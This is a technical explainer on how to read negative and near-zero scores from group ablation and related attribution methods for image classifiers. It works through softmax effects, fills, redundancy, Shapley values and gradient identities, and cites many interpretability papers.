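A classifier's last layer usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, and some weights are negative. Suppose the logit for "Irish setter" is 4 when the picture shows a reddish coat, and a spaniel's snout lowers it by 3. A dog with both gets a logit of 1. Ablating the snout raises the logit to 4, so the snout's attribution is −3.

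In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence, meaning that adding a feature to the image lowers the activation of a neuron or output. Ablation makes the same comparison in reverse if the fill removes the feature and changes nothing else. Hesse and colleagues argue that encoded absences matter most for telling similar classes apart, such as the Irish setter and the Sussex spaniel.

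These negative scores rarely appear in photographs of the target class, because a photograph of a setter has no spaniel's snout to ablate. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compute attributions for the target class on images of other classes. They built a small network by hand to detect movement to the right, in which one output subtracted any movement to the left. Attributions revealed the subtraction on a sequence with movement in both directions, but not on one with only rightward movement. The equivalent for group ablation is to ablate regions in photographs of spaniels while keeping "Irish setter" as the target. Hesse and colleagues caution that a negative score found this way doesn't prove that the network encodes the absence of a feature, because attributions can be noisy.

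### Support for a rival class

If the target is a probability, a region can get a negative score simply because it raises the probability of another class. In a photograph that the network GoogLeNet classified as "cockatoo", Zintgraf and colleagues found that the bird's face supported the class and parts of its body counted against it. The second most likely class was "white wolf", and they think the white body was evidence for that class.

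Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, describe an ox that the network VGG19 classified as a hartebeest, a kind of antelope. The horns scored negative for "ox" and positive for "hartebeest". All the hartebeests in ImageNet's training photographs have horns, but not all the oxen do.

A region can even support the target's logit and lower its probability. Suppose a model has only two classes, and ablating a region changes the outputs like this:

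| Output | Intact | Region ablated | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's logit | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Rival's logit | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Target's probability | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.36 |

The region supports both classes, but it supports the rival ten times as much as the target. Removing it lowers the target's score slightly and the rival's score much more, so the target's probability rises. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows the same reversal in a picture of a train. The locomotive contributes to the raw score for "passenger car", but it counts against that class when the output being explained is a ratio of class probabilities.

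Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, proved when this happens. Let a be the region's attribution for the target's logit and a(r) its attribution for the logit of rival r. The attribution for the target's probability is negative when

exp(a) < Σ w(r) × exp(a(r))

where w(r) is rival r's share of the rivals' total probability in the ablated image. In the example, exp(0.2) is 1.22 and exp(2.0) is 7.39, so the condition holds.

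A region can have a negative attribution even when it raises the target's logit, because the softmax exponentiates logits and a large increase for one unlikely rival class can lower the target's probability. Suppose the ablated image has probabilities of 0.50 for the target, 0.45 for rival A and 0.05 for rival B. Restoring the region adds 1.0 to the target's logit and 4.0 to B's, and leaves A's unchanged. The target's probability falls to 0.30, so the region's attribution is −0.20.

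*ECSEL* (2026) derives a simpler rule for very small changes, in which a class becomes more probable only if its logit gains more than the probability-weighted average gain of all classes. For the ablated image in the last example, that average is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 4.0 = 0.7. The target gained 1.0, so under this rule its probability should rise, but it falls because ablation is too large a change for the rule to hold.

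Conversely, a region that lowers the target's logit slightly and the rival's a lot has a negative attribution for the logit and a positive one for the probability. As in the example of the bottles and "monitor", a logit attribution can also be negative just because the region lowers every logit by the same amount. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses such a uniform shift to distort Grad-CAM heatmaps. The paper describes a network altered to add the same amount to every logit, with that amount depending on the activity in one corner of the network's last pooling layer.

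One remedy is to attribute the difference between two logits, as *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) does for concepts inside a network. In the two-class example, the target class's logit minus the other class's logit rises from 0 to 1.8 when the region is removed, so the attribution is −1.8. Anything that shifts both logits equally cancels out. With 1,000 classes, though, the difference compares the target class with only the one class that the user picked. According to *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), explaining a softmax probability amounts to a weighted contrast with all the other classes.

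### Clutter that dilutes the evidence

Many convolutional networks average their last features over all positions in the image before they compute the logits. ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 = 49 positions for a standard input. Suppose the evidence for "dog" is 9.8 at ten positions and 0 at the other 39. The average is 98 / 49 = 2.0. Removing 20 positions with clutter from the average raises it to 98 / 29 = 3.4. The clutter therefore has an attribution of −1.4, although it contains no evidence for or against any class.

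This requires the network to leave the removed positions out of the average, as in Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking method. Deleting tokens from a vision transformer can have a similar effect, because attention divides a fixed total weight among the remaining tokens.

With a grey fill, the network still averages over all 49 positions. Replacing clutter with grey therefore raises the logit only if grey scores higher than the clutter did, or if the clutter was disturbing the features at neighbouring positions. So dilution alone can't explain the monitors' slightly negative score for "wine bottle", which Captum's tutorial attributes to clutter.

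### Evidence added by the fill

Dabkowski and Gal (2017) argue in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that every way of removing part of an image also adds something. In their example, a green fill may suggest grass and so raise the probability of classes that often appear on grass, such as "giraffe". If "giraffe" is the target, covering a brick wall with green could give the wall a negative attribution because the green raises the probability of "giraffe", even though the wall itself does not lower it.

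Other fills have the same problem:

- **Black.** With black fill, ResNet-50 often mistakes a prairie grouse for a black grouse, according to Balasubramanian and Feizi. If "black grouse" is the target, many parts of a prairie grouse could therefore get negative scores. Black can raise scores even without a class that resembles it: *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) describes a classifier that gives relatively high scores to all its classes for a completely black image.
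- **Blur.** Choi and colleagues point out that a model trained on blurred or recoloured images can be as confident about a blurred image as about the original, or more so. Blurring a harmless region might then raise the target.

A fill can also hide a negative score. VGG19 gave "ptarmigan" a probability of 0.44 for a photograph that Yi and colleagues examined. Replacing part of the bird with Gaussian noise lowered the probability to 0.19, but replacing part of the background lowered it to 0.16. If the fill lowers the target wherever it is applied, a region that counts mildly against the class will still get a positive score.

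Dabkowski and Gal train a network to draw masks around the important parts of an image. They vary the fill at random during training so that the network can't exploit any one kind. They use a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise the other half.

### Do negative regions really count against a class?

Yi and colleagues tested this by removing the negative regions. They scored patches of 8 × 8 pixels. To remove a patch, they replaced it with contents that a network trained on ImageNet predicted from the surrounding 24 × 24 pixels, and they averaged the classifier's output over several predictions. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to this average, so a score of −1 means that removing the patch doubles the probability. As they removed more of the negative evidence from 4,500 ImageNet test images, the average probability of the top class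 rose.

The result shows that the effects of single patches don't simply cancel out when many patches are replaced at once. It is weaker evidence about what the patches mean. Each patch had a negative score because replacing it raised this same probability, so some rise was expected. The probability would also rise if the patches merely supported rival classes. The test covers only the scores of Yi and colleagues, although their method closely resembles group ablation with a realistic fill.

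Cai and colleagues asked instead whether negative pixels still contain information about the class. They deleted the 90% of pixels with the highest attributions from every image, leaving the most negative ones, and trained a new network on what was left. If negative pixels were useless for recognising the class, the network's accuracy should have been low.

| Dataset | Random deletion (%) | Deletion by Integrated Gradients (%) |
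|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.5 |
| STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.7 |

On two of the three datasets, the new networks did far better with the negative pixels than with random ones. Cai and colleagues explain that negative pixels are often features the target class shares with a rival class. In one image of a 7, the negative pixels traced a 1. That stroke favours "1" while the rest of the 7 is visible, but a new network can learn to recognise 7s from the stroke alone. Some of the accuracy may also come from the pattern of surviving pixels, which depends on the class being explained. The test covered Integrated Gradients and two other gradient-based methods, but not ablation.

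*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) compared ways of reading negative scores on data for which the right answer was known. Its ANDOR datasets consist of short rows of numbers instead of images. Logical AND, OR and XOR gates determine whether each row's label is true or false, and some inputs have no effect. Schwenke and Atzmueller trained small convolutional networks and transformers on 21 of these datasets and scored the inputs with 14 attribution methods. A method failed on a row if any irrelevant input scored higher than an input needed for the label. For each method, they chose the reading with the fewest failures.

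| Reading | A score of −2 becomes | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| As is | −2 | 7 methods, including Grad-CAM, attention and SHAP-IQ |
| Cutoff | 0 | feature permutation, KernelSHAP, DeepLift, one version of LRP |
| Absolute | 2 | Integrated Gradients, Deconvolution, Guided Grad-CAM |

Setting negative scores to zero can create ties but can't reverse the order of two inputs, and a tie is not a failure by the definition above. This cutoff should therefore never do worse than keeping the scores. For the seven methods in the first row, keeping negative scores can at best have tied with the cutoff, so these methods are not a majority in favor of keeping them. The tie is obvious for attention, because attention weights are never negative.

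Feature permutation and KernelSHAP both replace inputs and record the change in the output, as ablation does, and for both, absolute values led to more failures than the cutoff did. A large negative score was therefore poor evidence that the label depended on the input. It was better evidence for Integrated Gradients, where absolute values worked best. A negative score doesn't mean the same thing in every method. *Improving Deep Neural Network Classification Confidence using Heatmap-based eXplainable AI* (2022) describes negative heatmap values that make the predicted class more likely, because the inputs they belong to are also negative.

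No reading made the scores reliable. Averaged over the two labels, the failure rate with the best reading was 26% for Integrated Gradients, 35% for feature permutation and 45% for KernelSHAP. Schwenke and Atzmueller did not test feature ablation, and their inputs were rows of a few numbers, which are very different from photographs. However, they argue that recognising objects mostly involves AND and OR, since an object is a combination of parts that can each look different.

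### How to tell the causes apart

Four checks help find out why a region has a negative score. The first two need no further model runs, because each run already returns the logits of all classes.

1. Compare the region's attributions for the target's logit and for its probability. If only the probability has a negative attribution, the region supports a rival more than it supports the target.
2. Use the rival as the target. A region that supports the rival should have a clearly positive attribution for the rival's logit. It is worth looking at several rivals, as the example with the unlikely class B shows.
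3. Place a control patch elsewhere in the image, as with the bottles. If the target rises there too, the original region's contents are probably not the reason.
4. Repeat the ablation with other fills. The intact image is the same each time, so any difference between the attributions comes entirely from the fills.

The results tend to form these patterns:

| Cause of the negative score | Target's logit after ablation | Control patch elsewhere | Other fills |
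|---|---|---|---|
| Region lowers the target's logit | rises | little effect | sign stays negative |
| Region supports a rival | falls or barely changes | little effect | sign stays negative |
| Clutter dilutes the evidence | rises | target rises too | sign stays negative |
| Fill adds evidence for the target | rises | target rises too | sign may change |

A region's attribution can be negative for several reasons at once. Horns can lower the logit for "ox" and also raise the one for "hartebeest", and the logits show how much each effect matters. A single control patch can mislead, because the same fill may look like grass at the bottom of a picture but not at the top. For dilution, the comparison is valid only if the control also removes positions from the average instead of painting over them.

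Even if all the checks point to the region's contents, the result may not hold for other photographs. For example, a spaniel's snout may lower the "Irish setter" score in one picture only because of the pose or the light.

### What is lost without the sign?

Some heatmaps show only positive scores, and others show absolute values. In the photograph where a dog contributes 3.0 to the logit for "dog" and a cat contributes −2.5, the first kind of map makes the cat look irrelevant, while the second makes it seem to support "dog" almost as strongly as the dog does.

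Losing the negative scores matters most when someone wants to understand a mistake. VGG19 classified a parachute as a balloon, and Yi and colleagues found that the orange fabric supported "balloon" while the ropes counted against it, since balloons don't have such ropes. A map of positive scores would leave out the ropes, which are the best clue to how the two classes differ for the network. A map of absolute values would highlight them and suggest that they helped cause the mistake. Hesse and colleagues note that many attribution methods keep only the size of the scores and so hide which features lower the output. *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* instead looks specifically for pixels that interfere with the correct class.

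Absolute values are suitable for finding which regions affect the target, whether they raise or lower it. Cai and colleagues deleted the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute values and retrained only the network's last layer. On MNIST, accuracy with Integrated Gradients fell to 11.4%, barely above guessing, compared with 32.9% for random deletion. But on CIFAR-10 it was 19.7%, compared with 19.1% for random deletion, so large absolute values did not identify the useful pixels there.

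## What does an attribution near zero mean?

An attribution near zero means that replacing the region with the baseline hardly changed the target while every other region stayed in place. The model may still use the region. Another region may carry the same evidence, parts of the region that raise and lower the target may cancel out, or the region may already look like the baseline. The zero may also be an artifact, either because no mask covers the pixels or because the colour scale hides a small value.

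| Possible cause | Check | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|
| The colour scale hides the value | Print the number | None |
| No mask covers the pixels | Look for them in the masks, then ablate them as a group | One |
| The region resembles the baseline | Compare their pixels, then try another fill | One per fill |
| The target is a probability close to 1 | Use the logit instead | None, if the logits are saved |
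| Helpful and harmful parts cancel | Split the region and ablate each part | One per part |
| Another region carries the same evidence | Ablate both regions together | One per combination |

If these checks reveal nothing, the model most likely does not use the region, just as it might not use a bicycle when the target is "bus".

### Zeros from the display, the mask or the baseline

The near-zero attribution for the background in the photograph of bottles and monitors was read from a coloured map, where small values are hard to judge. The optional colour bar in Captum's plotting function doesn't help, because it shows the rescaled values from −1 to 1, not logits.

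The function's "positive" setting can also hide large negative effects, because it replaces every negative value with zero before drawing. The default setting plots absolute values, and the "all" setting, which the bottle tutorial uses, keeps both signs.

The rescaling can also make negligible values look important. The function prints a warning only if the value it divides by is below 0.00001, so a map whose strongest value is 0.00002 appears in full colour with no warning.

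An attribution of exactly 0 often occurs because Captum's ablation routine never tested the pixels or because the region equals the baseline. In the second case, the average distance between the region's pixels and the baseline is also 0. If that distance is small but not 0, the attribution may be small because the ablation changed so little, and a different fill gives a better test.

### Cancellation and flat probabilities

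Splitting a region reveals cancellation like that between the dog and the cat, but it can also create new zeros, as it did with the two halves of the dog's face. A region with an unexpected attribution of zero is therefore worth testing both in smaller pieces and as part of a larger group.

Softmax can also turn a large change in logits into a tiny change in probability. Suppose a model has two classes and the target's logit leads by 9.2, which gives a probability of 0.9999. Ablating a region cuts the lead to 7.2, which lowers the probability only to 0.9993. The region's attribution is then 2.0 if the output measured is the difference in logits, but 0.0006 if it is the probability.

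### A zebra without its head

Attributions near zero are hardest to interpret when they come from redundancy. In *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, Gu and Tresp (2019) removed parts of a photograph of two zebras and recorded the probability that each of five classifiers gave to "zebra".

| Classifier | Intact | Head removed | Part of the body removed | Another part removed |
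|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

The largest drop is 0.0094, for DenseNet without the head. The stripes are presumably why the classifiers recognise the zebra, but the stripes left after a segment is removed are enough for the prediction, so no part appears to matter much. Gu and Tresp call this saturation, meaning that several features support a class and the output stays the same when some of them disappear. Filling the holes with random noise led to the same conclusion.

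Because the probabilities are so close to 1, softmax could explain some of the flatness. Gu and Tresp therefore repeated the test with logits, but the saturation persisted in some cases, for example in Inception-v3 and ResNet. Using logits is still a sensible first step, but it can't remove redundancy that arises earlier in the network.

### Two functions that single-group ablation misjudges

Two small functions show what goes wrong. Each has two groups, a and b, which equal 1 when present and 0 when ablated.

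| Groups present | min(1, a + b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 |
| b only | 1 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The function min(1, a + b) reaches 1 with either group alone, like a classifier that recognises a zebra from either of two patches of stripes. Ablating only a or only b leaves the output at 1, so each has an attribution of 0. Ablating both lowers the output to 0, so their joint effect is 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network with this behaviour to argue that methods based on altering the input can underestimate features whose contribution has saturated.

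The function a × b depends on both groups being present, like the earlier example of two pixels that count only together. Each group has an attribution of 1, and removing both together also has an effect of only 1.

The single-group attributions therefore add up to 0 for the first function and 2 for the second, while the total effect is 1 for both. These differ because the total effect is the drop from removing a plus the further drop from removing b once a is gone, whereas the attribution of b is the drop from removing b while a is still there. The sum equals the total effect only if the effect of removing b doesn't depend on whether a is there.

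The interaction between two groups measures this discrepancy:

I_ab = A_ab − A_a − A_b

Here A_ab is the joint effect, and A_a and A_b are the single-group attributions. For min(1, a + b), the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For a × b, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is positive when the single-group attributions add up to less than the joint effect, which is typical of redundant groups. It is negative when they add up to more, which is typical of groups that work only together, and 0 when they add up to exactly the joint effect.

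### Ablating groups together

Measuring an interaction takes one extra run per pair, since the single-group attributions are already available. Suppose ablating either zebra alone lowers the logit by 0.3 and ablating both lowers it by 8.0. The interaction is 8.0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 7.4, so the two small scores came from redundancy. With 12 regions there are 66 pairs, which brings the total from 13 runs to 79. With 200 superpixels there are 19,900 pairs.

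Ablating regions in pairs can still miss what they contribute. If any one of three bottles is sufficient for "wine bottle", ablating one or two of them does not change the score, so every pair has an interaction of 0. Only ablating all three lowers the score. Twelve regions form 220 triples, so it is better to choose obvious candidates, such as objects of the same kind, than to try every combination.

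Ablating all the near-zero regions at once is a quicker first test, since it takes a single run. If the target falls sharply, some of the regions are redundant with each other, and repeatedly halving the set can help find which. If the target hardly changes, the prediction didn't need any of these regions while the high-scoring ones were present, unless effects within the set cancelled.

This test can still miss a backup. Take the function max(2a, b), which equals 2 when both groups are present. Ablating a lowers it to 1 and ablating b leaves it at 2, so b has an attribution of 0. But b keeps the output from falling to 0 when a is ablated. Because a has a high score, it isn't among the near-zero regions, so ablating those regions together doesn't reveal b's role.

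Ablating both segments together also covers more of the image with fill, which can lower the target score by itself and be mistaken for redundancy. Covering two irrelevant areas of the same size controls for this.

*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) scores a region by how many other regions must be ablated first for its own removal to change the predicted class. A region is a cause of the classification if there is a set of other regions such that removing the set, or any part of it, leaves the predicted class unchanged, but removing the set and the region together changes it. If the smallest such set has k members, the region's score, called its responsibility, is 1 / (k + 1).

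For the three bottles, two must be removed before removing the third changes the predicted class, so each has a responsibility of 1/3. For min(1, a + b), with an output of 1 counting as the class, each group has 1/2, and for a × b each has 1. A region has 0 if removing it never changes the class, whatever else is removed. Unlike an ablation score, responsibility therefore distinguishes a redundant region from an ignored one. But it depends only on whether the predicted class changes, not on how far the score moves.

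Computing responsibility exactly for every pixel is intractable, because the number of sets grows exponentially. Chockler and colleagues divide the image into four parts, which have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and subdivide the parts with a responsibility above zero. They repeat this with different random divisions and average the results, because a single division can be uninformative. For example, an object in the exact centre of the image could give all four parts the same score.

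### Keeping only one region

The opposite of ablating a region is to keep it and ablate everything else. The score is then the output with only that region present, minus the output for the baseline alone. With K regions, this takes K + 1 runs in addition to the K + 1 for ordinary ablation.

Keeping either group alone gives it a score of 1 for min(1, a + b) and 0 for a × b, the reverse of the ablation scores. A region with an ablation score near 0 and a high keep-one score is sufficient but not necessary, while a region with the opposite pattern is necessary but not sufficient. If both scores are near 0, the region either has no effect or matters only in combinations that neither test covers.

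The main drawback is that fill covers almost the whole picture, which makes the out-of-distribution objection much more serious. Gu and Tresp avoid the fill by cutting out a square patch, enlarging it to the classifier's input size and classifying it alone. They warn that this works best with classifiers that tolerate changes of scale and position, and that it doesn't suit models trained on centred objects, such as handwritten digits.

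They also score the patches differently, by taking the drop in output when only one patch remains and sharing it equally among the missing patches. For max(1, 1, 0), where ordinary ablation gives all three inputs 0, this gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But the result depends on the irrelevant third input. For max(1, 1), keeping one input is the same as ablating the other, so both inputs score 0 again.

### Shapley values over segments

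A Shapley value accounts for every combination of groups by averaging a group's contribution over all the orders in which the groups can be added to the baseline. Two groups have two possible orders. With min(1, a + b), the first group added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0. With a × b, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. Each group therefore averages 0.5 in both functions, and the two values sum to the total effect of 1.

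For K groups, Lin and colleagues give the formula as

φ_i = (1/K) × Σ [f(S with i) − f(S)] / C(K − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over all sets S of groups that don't include i, |S| is the number of groups in S, and C(K − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. The formula averages the effect of adding i over the sets of each size, then averages those results over the sizes. In the three-bottle example, adding a bottle makes a difference only when S is empty, so each bottle's value is 1/3.

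The Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory, shows how this differs from ablation. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) describes it as what a set contributes beyond the contributions of its members and smaller subsets. For two groups, it is f(a and b) − f(a only) − f(b only) + f(neither), which is the interaction defined above with the sign reversed.

| Function | Dividend of a | Dividend of b | Dividend of the pair |
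|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a × b | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ablating *a* removes every dividend that involves *a*, so its attribution is 1 − 1 = 0 for the first function and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second. The Shapley value counts only half of the pair's dividend, which gives 0.5 for both functions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) likewise distinguishes a feature's full individual effect, measured by removing that feature alone, from the partial effect measured by Shapley values.

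Shapley values add up to the total change in output and reveal redundant regions, but they don't show how regions interact. The functions min(1, a + b), a × b and (a + b) / 2 all give groups a and b a Shapley value of 0.5 each, although the first reaches 1 when either group is present, the second only when both are, and in the third each group adds 0.5 independently. A Shapley value should therefore accompany the ablation score, not replace it. A Shapley value can also be near zero for a region that matters, if the region raises the target score in some combinations and lowers it in others.

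Captum estimates Shapley values from random orders, 25 by default. For 12 regions, this takes 12 × 25 + 1 = 301 runs. Its exact version goes through every order, which takes 6 × 720 = 4,320 runs for six groups. The documentation recommends the exact version only for fewer than about seven groups. The documented version doesn't use the shortcut of running each combination of groups once, which would take 2⁶ = 64 runs for six groups.

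Gaps in the mask's numbering add many runs here, because the code counts groups up to the highest id. The bottle photograph's original mask would need 256 × 25 + 1 = 6,401 runs instead of 101.

Random orders also make the estimates noisy. For min(1, a + b), a's contribution is either 0 or 1 in each order, so the average over 25 orders has a standard error of 0.1. A small Shapley value from the default setting may therefore need more orders before its sign is reliable.

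### LIME's regression on random subsets

LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for random selections of segments. If all four versions of the two-group image count equally, the weight of a is the average output with a present minus the average without it. For min(1, a + b), this is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and for a × b it is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. LIME thus gives the redundant groups nonzero weights, but like Shapley values, these weights don't distinguish the two functions.

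A large fitting error is a sign that the linear model is missing something. In both examples, the model is off by 0.25 for every version of the image because it can't reproduce an interaction. When the linear model fits badly, a small LIME weight is weak evidence that the segment doesn't matter.

LIME usually gives more influence to versions that resemble the intact picture. If versions with only one segment missing dominate, the regression weights approach the single-group attributions, and the weights of redundant regions drop back towards 0. The result therefore depends on how the versions are weighted as well as on the classifier. With K segments, the regression needs at least K + 1 versions to determine the segment weights and a constant, and usually many more for stable estimates. Its advantage is that the user can choose the number of runs without listing all pairs or orders.

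### H-Sets: finding pixels that act together

These remedies start from regions that someone has already chosen. H-Sets, a method from Mehrotra and colleagues, instead searches for pixels that act together. It uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that show how the slope for one input value changes with another. For a × b, the slope for a is b, so the second derivative with respect to a and b is 1. For a + b, the slope for a doesn't depend on b, so that second derivative is 0.

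The method works in five steps:

1. Segment the picture with SAM and find the input value with the highest Integrated Gradients score in a segment.
2. Compute the second derivatives of the target's logit for that value paired with every other one.
3. Add the values whose second derivative exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default.
4. Continue from the added values until the set has 2,000 members or no more qualify.
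5. Repeat in other segments until there are five sets, then score each set using gradients along a path from the baseline to the image.

Before step 2, the method replaces the network's ReLU functions, which have a kink at zero, with a smooth approximation that has usable second derivatives.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the maps on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates and measuring how much accuracy fell. The table gives the ImageNet results, and higher values are better. MoXI is an earlier method that measures interactions between patches.

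| Network | Integrated Gradients | MoXI | H-Sets | H-Sets from random starting points | Seconds per image (H-Sets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 24 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 17 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 46 |

H-Sets did best on all four networks, but partly because of its starting points. With random starting points, it did worse than Integrated Gradients alone on ResNet-101 and no better on DenseNet-121. On photographs of birds, it did worse on three of the four networks. Integrated Gradients takes at most 0.25 seconds per ImageNet image, so the search for interactions adds a lot of time by comparison, for a gain that depends partly on Integrated Gradients itself.

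H-Sets is also less suited to explaining near-zero scores than its purpose suggests. Step 3 accepts only positive second derivatives, like that of a × b. Redundant inputs usually have negative ones, because each adds less when the other is present. The second derivative is 0 where the output is flat, as min(1, a + b) is when both groups are present. The method as published would therefore tend to miss the same pairs that single-group ablation misses. Its scores are also never negative, and they include the effects of both single pixels and interactions.

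### Sum-of-Parts: building the groups into the model

Another approach is to build a model whose group scores add up by design. The theorem that You and colleagues proved about groups motivated their system, Sum-of-Parts. One trained component selects up to 20 groups of image patches, each covering 20% of the image. An existing, unchanged classifier then scores each group with the rest of the image blanked out. A second trained component assigns the groups weights, many of them zero. The output is the weighted sum of the groups' scores, so the contributions add up to it exactly.

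This reduces accuracy. On ImageNet-S, Sum-of-Parts had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 9.7% for the vision transformer it was built on. It was still the most accurate of the self-attributing models compared, including one that kept only the top 20% of features according to SHAP and had an error rate of 30.6%. Accuracy levelled off at about five groups, so most of the 20 runs per image may be unnecessary.

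A group with zero weight contributes nothing to the output of Sum-of-Parts, but its contents may still be informative. If two groups of stripes are equally good evidence for "zebra", the system can produce the same output by giving each a weight of 0.5 or by giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0. The weights also depend on the whole picture, so a group with zero weight could gain weight if another group were removed. The contributions explain the new Sum-of-Parts model, so they are no substitute for testing a classifier that is already in use.

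### Is a small score different from noise?

A trained classifier normally returns the same output for the same image, so repeating an identical ablation doesn't measure noise. Rounding can make the output differ slightly between batch sizes or processors. Running the intact image with different batch sizes or processors shows how large these differences are, and an attribution no larger than that can't be distinguished from rounding error.

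Most of the uncertainty comes from the fill. In *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance*, Merrick replaces a feature with random possible values and averages the effect on a model's error over many replacements and data points. The same idea works for one region of one photograph. If ten random fills give an average attribution of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.20 / √10 = 0.063. A 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.08 to 0.20, so the score is not clearly different from zero.

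With enough fills, the interval would become narrow enough to exclude zero even for a trivial effect. It therefore helps to decide in advance how small an effect is too small to matter. If that limit is 0.25 logits, the interval above lies entirely between −0.25 and 0.25. This is better evidence that the effect is negligible than the fact that the interval includes zero.

Control patches, like those suggested for the bottles, can also show whether a small score stands out. Suppose a user places 19 of them at random in parts of the picture that should be irrelevant. If the region mattered no more than those patches, its score would be the largest of the 20 in absolute value only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the positions are comparable, so the figure is unreliable if the patches overlap heavily or cover only smooth sky.

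Among 100 regions with no real effect, about five would pass a 5% test by chance, so the user should confirm a small score that passes by repeating the test with new fills. A region that fails the test may still contain information the classifier uses if another region supplies the same information, because random fills and control patches leave the other regions in place. To rule that out, the user has to repeat the test with the suspected substitute region already ablated.

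## How is group ablation related mathematically to gradient-based methods?

Ablation measures the difference between a classifier's outputs on two inputs, while a gradient measures the slope of the output at one input. They are related because the difference equals the average slope along a path between the two inputs, multiplied by the path's length. Group ablation, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients can all be written as a slope multiplied by a distance, but they take the slope at different points.

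### The formulas

In the table, ∂f/∂x_i is the slope of the target f when only the input value x_i changes, x is the image and b is the baseline.

| Method | Score of input value i |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂f/∂x_i at x |
| Gradient × input | (x_i − b_i) × ∂f/∂x_i at x |
| Integrated Gradients | (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at b + t(x − b) dt, for t from 0 to 1 |

The integral is the average slope over all blends of the baseline and the image, from the baseline at t = 0 to the intact image at t = 1. Captum's version of gradient × input multiplies the gradient by x_i alone, which is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.

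*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between the first two rows with a forecast of capital, C = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the investments contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the forecast. Gradient × input and ablation both give these contributions. For example, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the forecast by $105,000.

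Grad-CAM takes its slopes at a convolutional layer inside the network. Such a layer outputs a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which records how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the heatmap L in two steps:

w_k = (1/Z) × Σ ∂f/∂A_k(p), summed over the positions p

L(p) = ReLU(Σ w_k × A_k(p)), summed over the feature maps k

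Here A_k(p) is the value of feature map k at position p, and Z is the number of positions. The weight w_k is therefore the average slope for map k. ReLU replaces negative values with 0.

### Ablation as an average slope

Ancona and colleagues showed that the ablation score of a single input value equals the value itself times an average slope, with a baseline of 0. The same argument works for a group G and any fixed baseline:

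1. Let x(t) be the image in which the values in G have moved a share t of the way from the baseline to their original values, while all other values stay as they were. Then x(0) is the ablated image and x(1) is the intact one.
2. The attribution A_G is f(x(1)) − f(x(0)). This difference equals the rate at which f changes with t, integrated from 0 to 1.
3. As t rises, each value in G moves at the rate x_i − b_i. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate Σ (x_i − b_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, summed over G. The values outside G don't move, so they add nothing.
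4. Integrating this rate gives the result:

A_G = Σ (x_i − b_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at x(t) dt, summed over i in G

The right-hand side contains infinitely many slopes, but ablation needs none of them, because the two endpoints already determine the total.

A one-variable function from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the identity. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the ablation score is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Gradient × input gives 0 because it uses only the slope at x = 2, which is 0.

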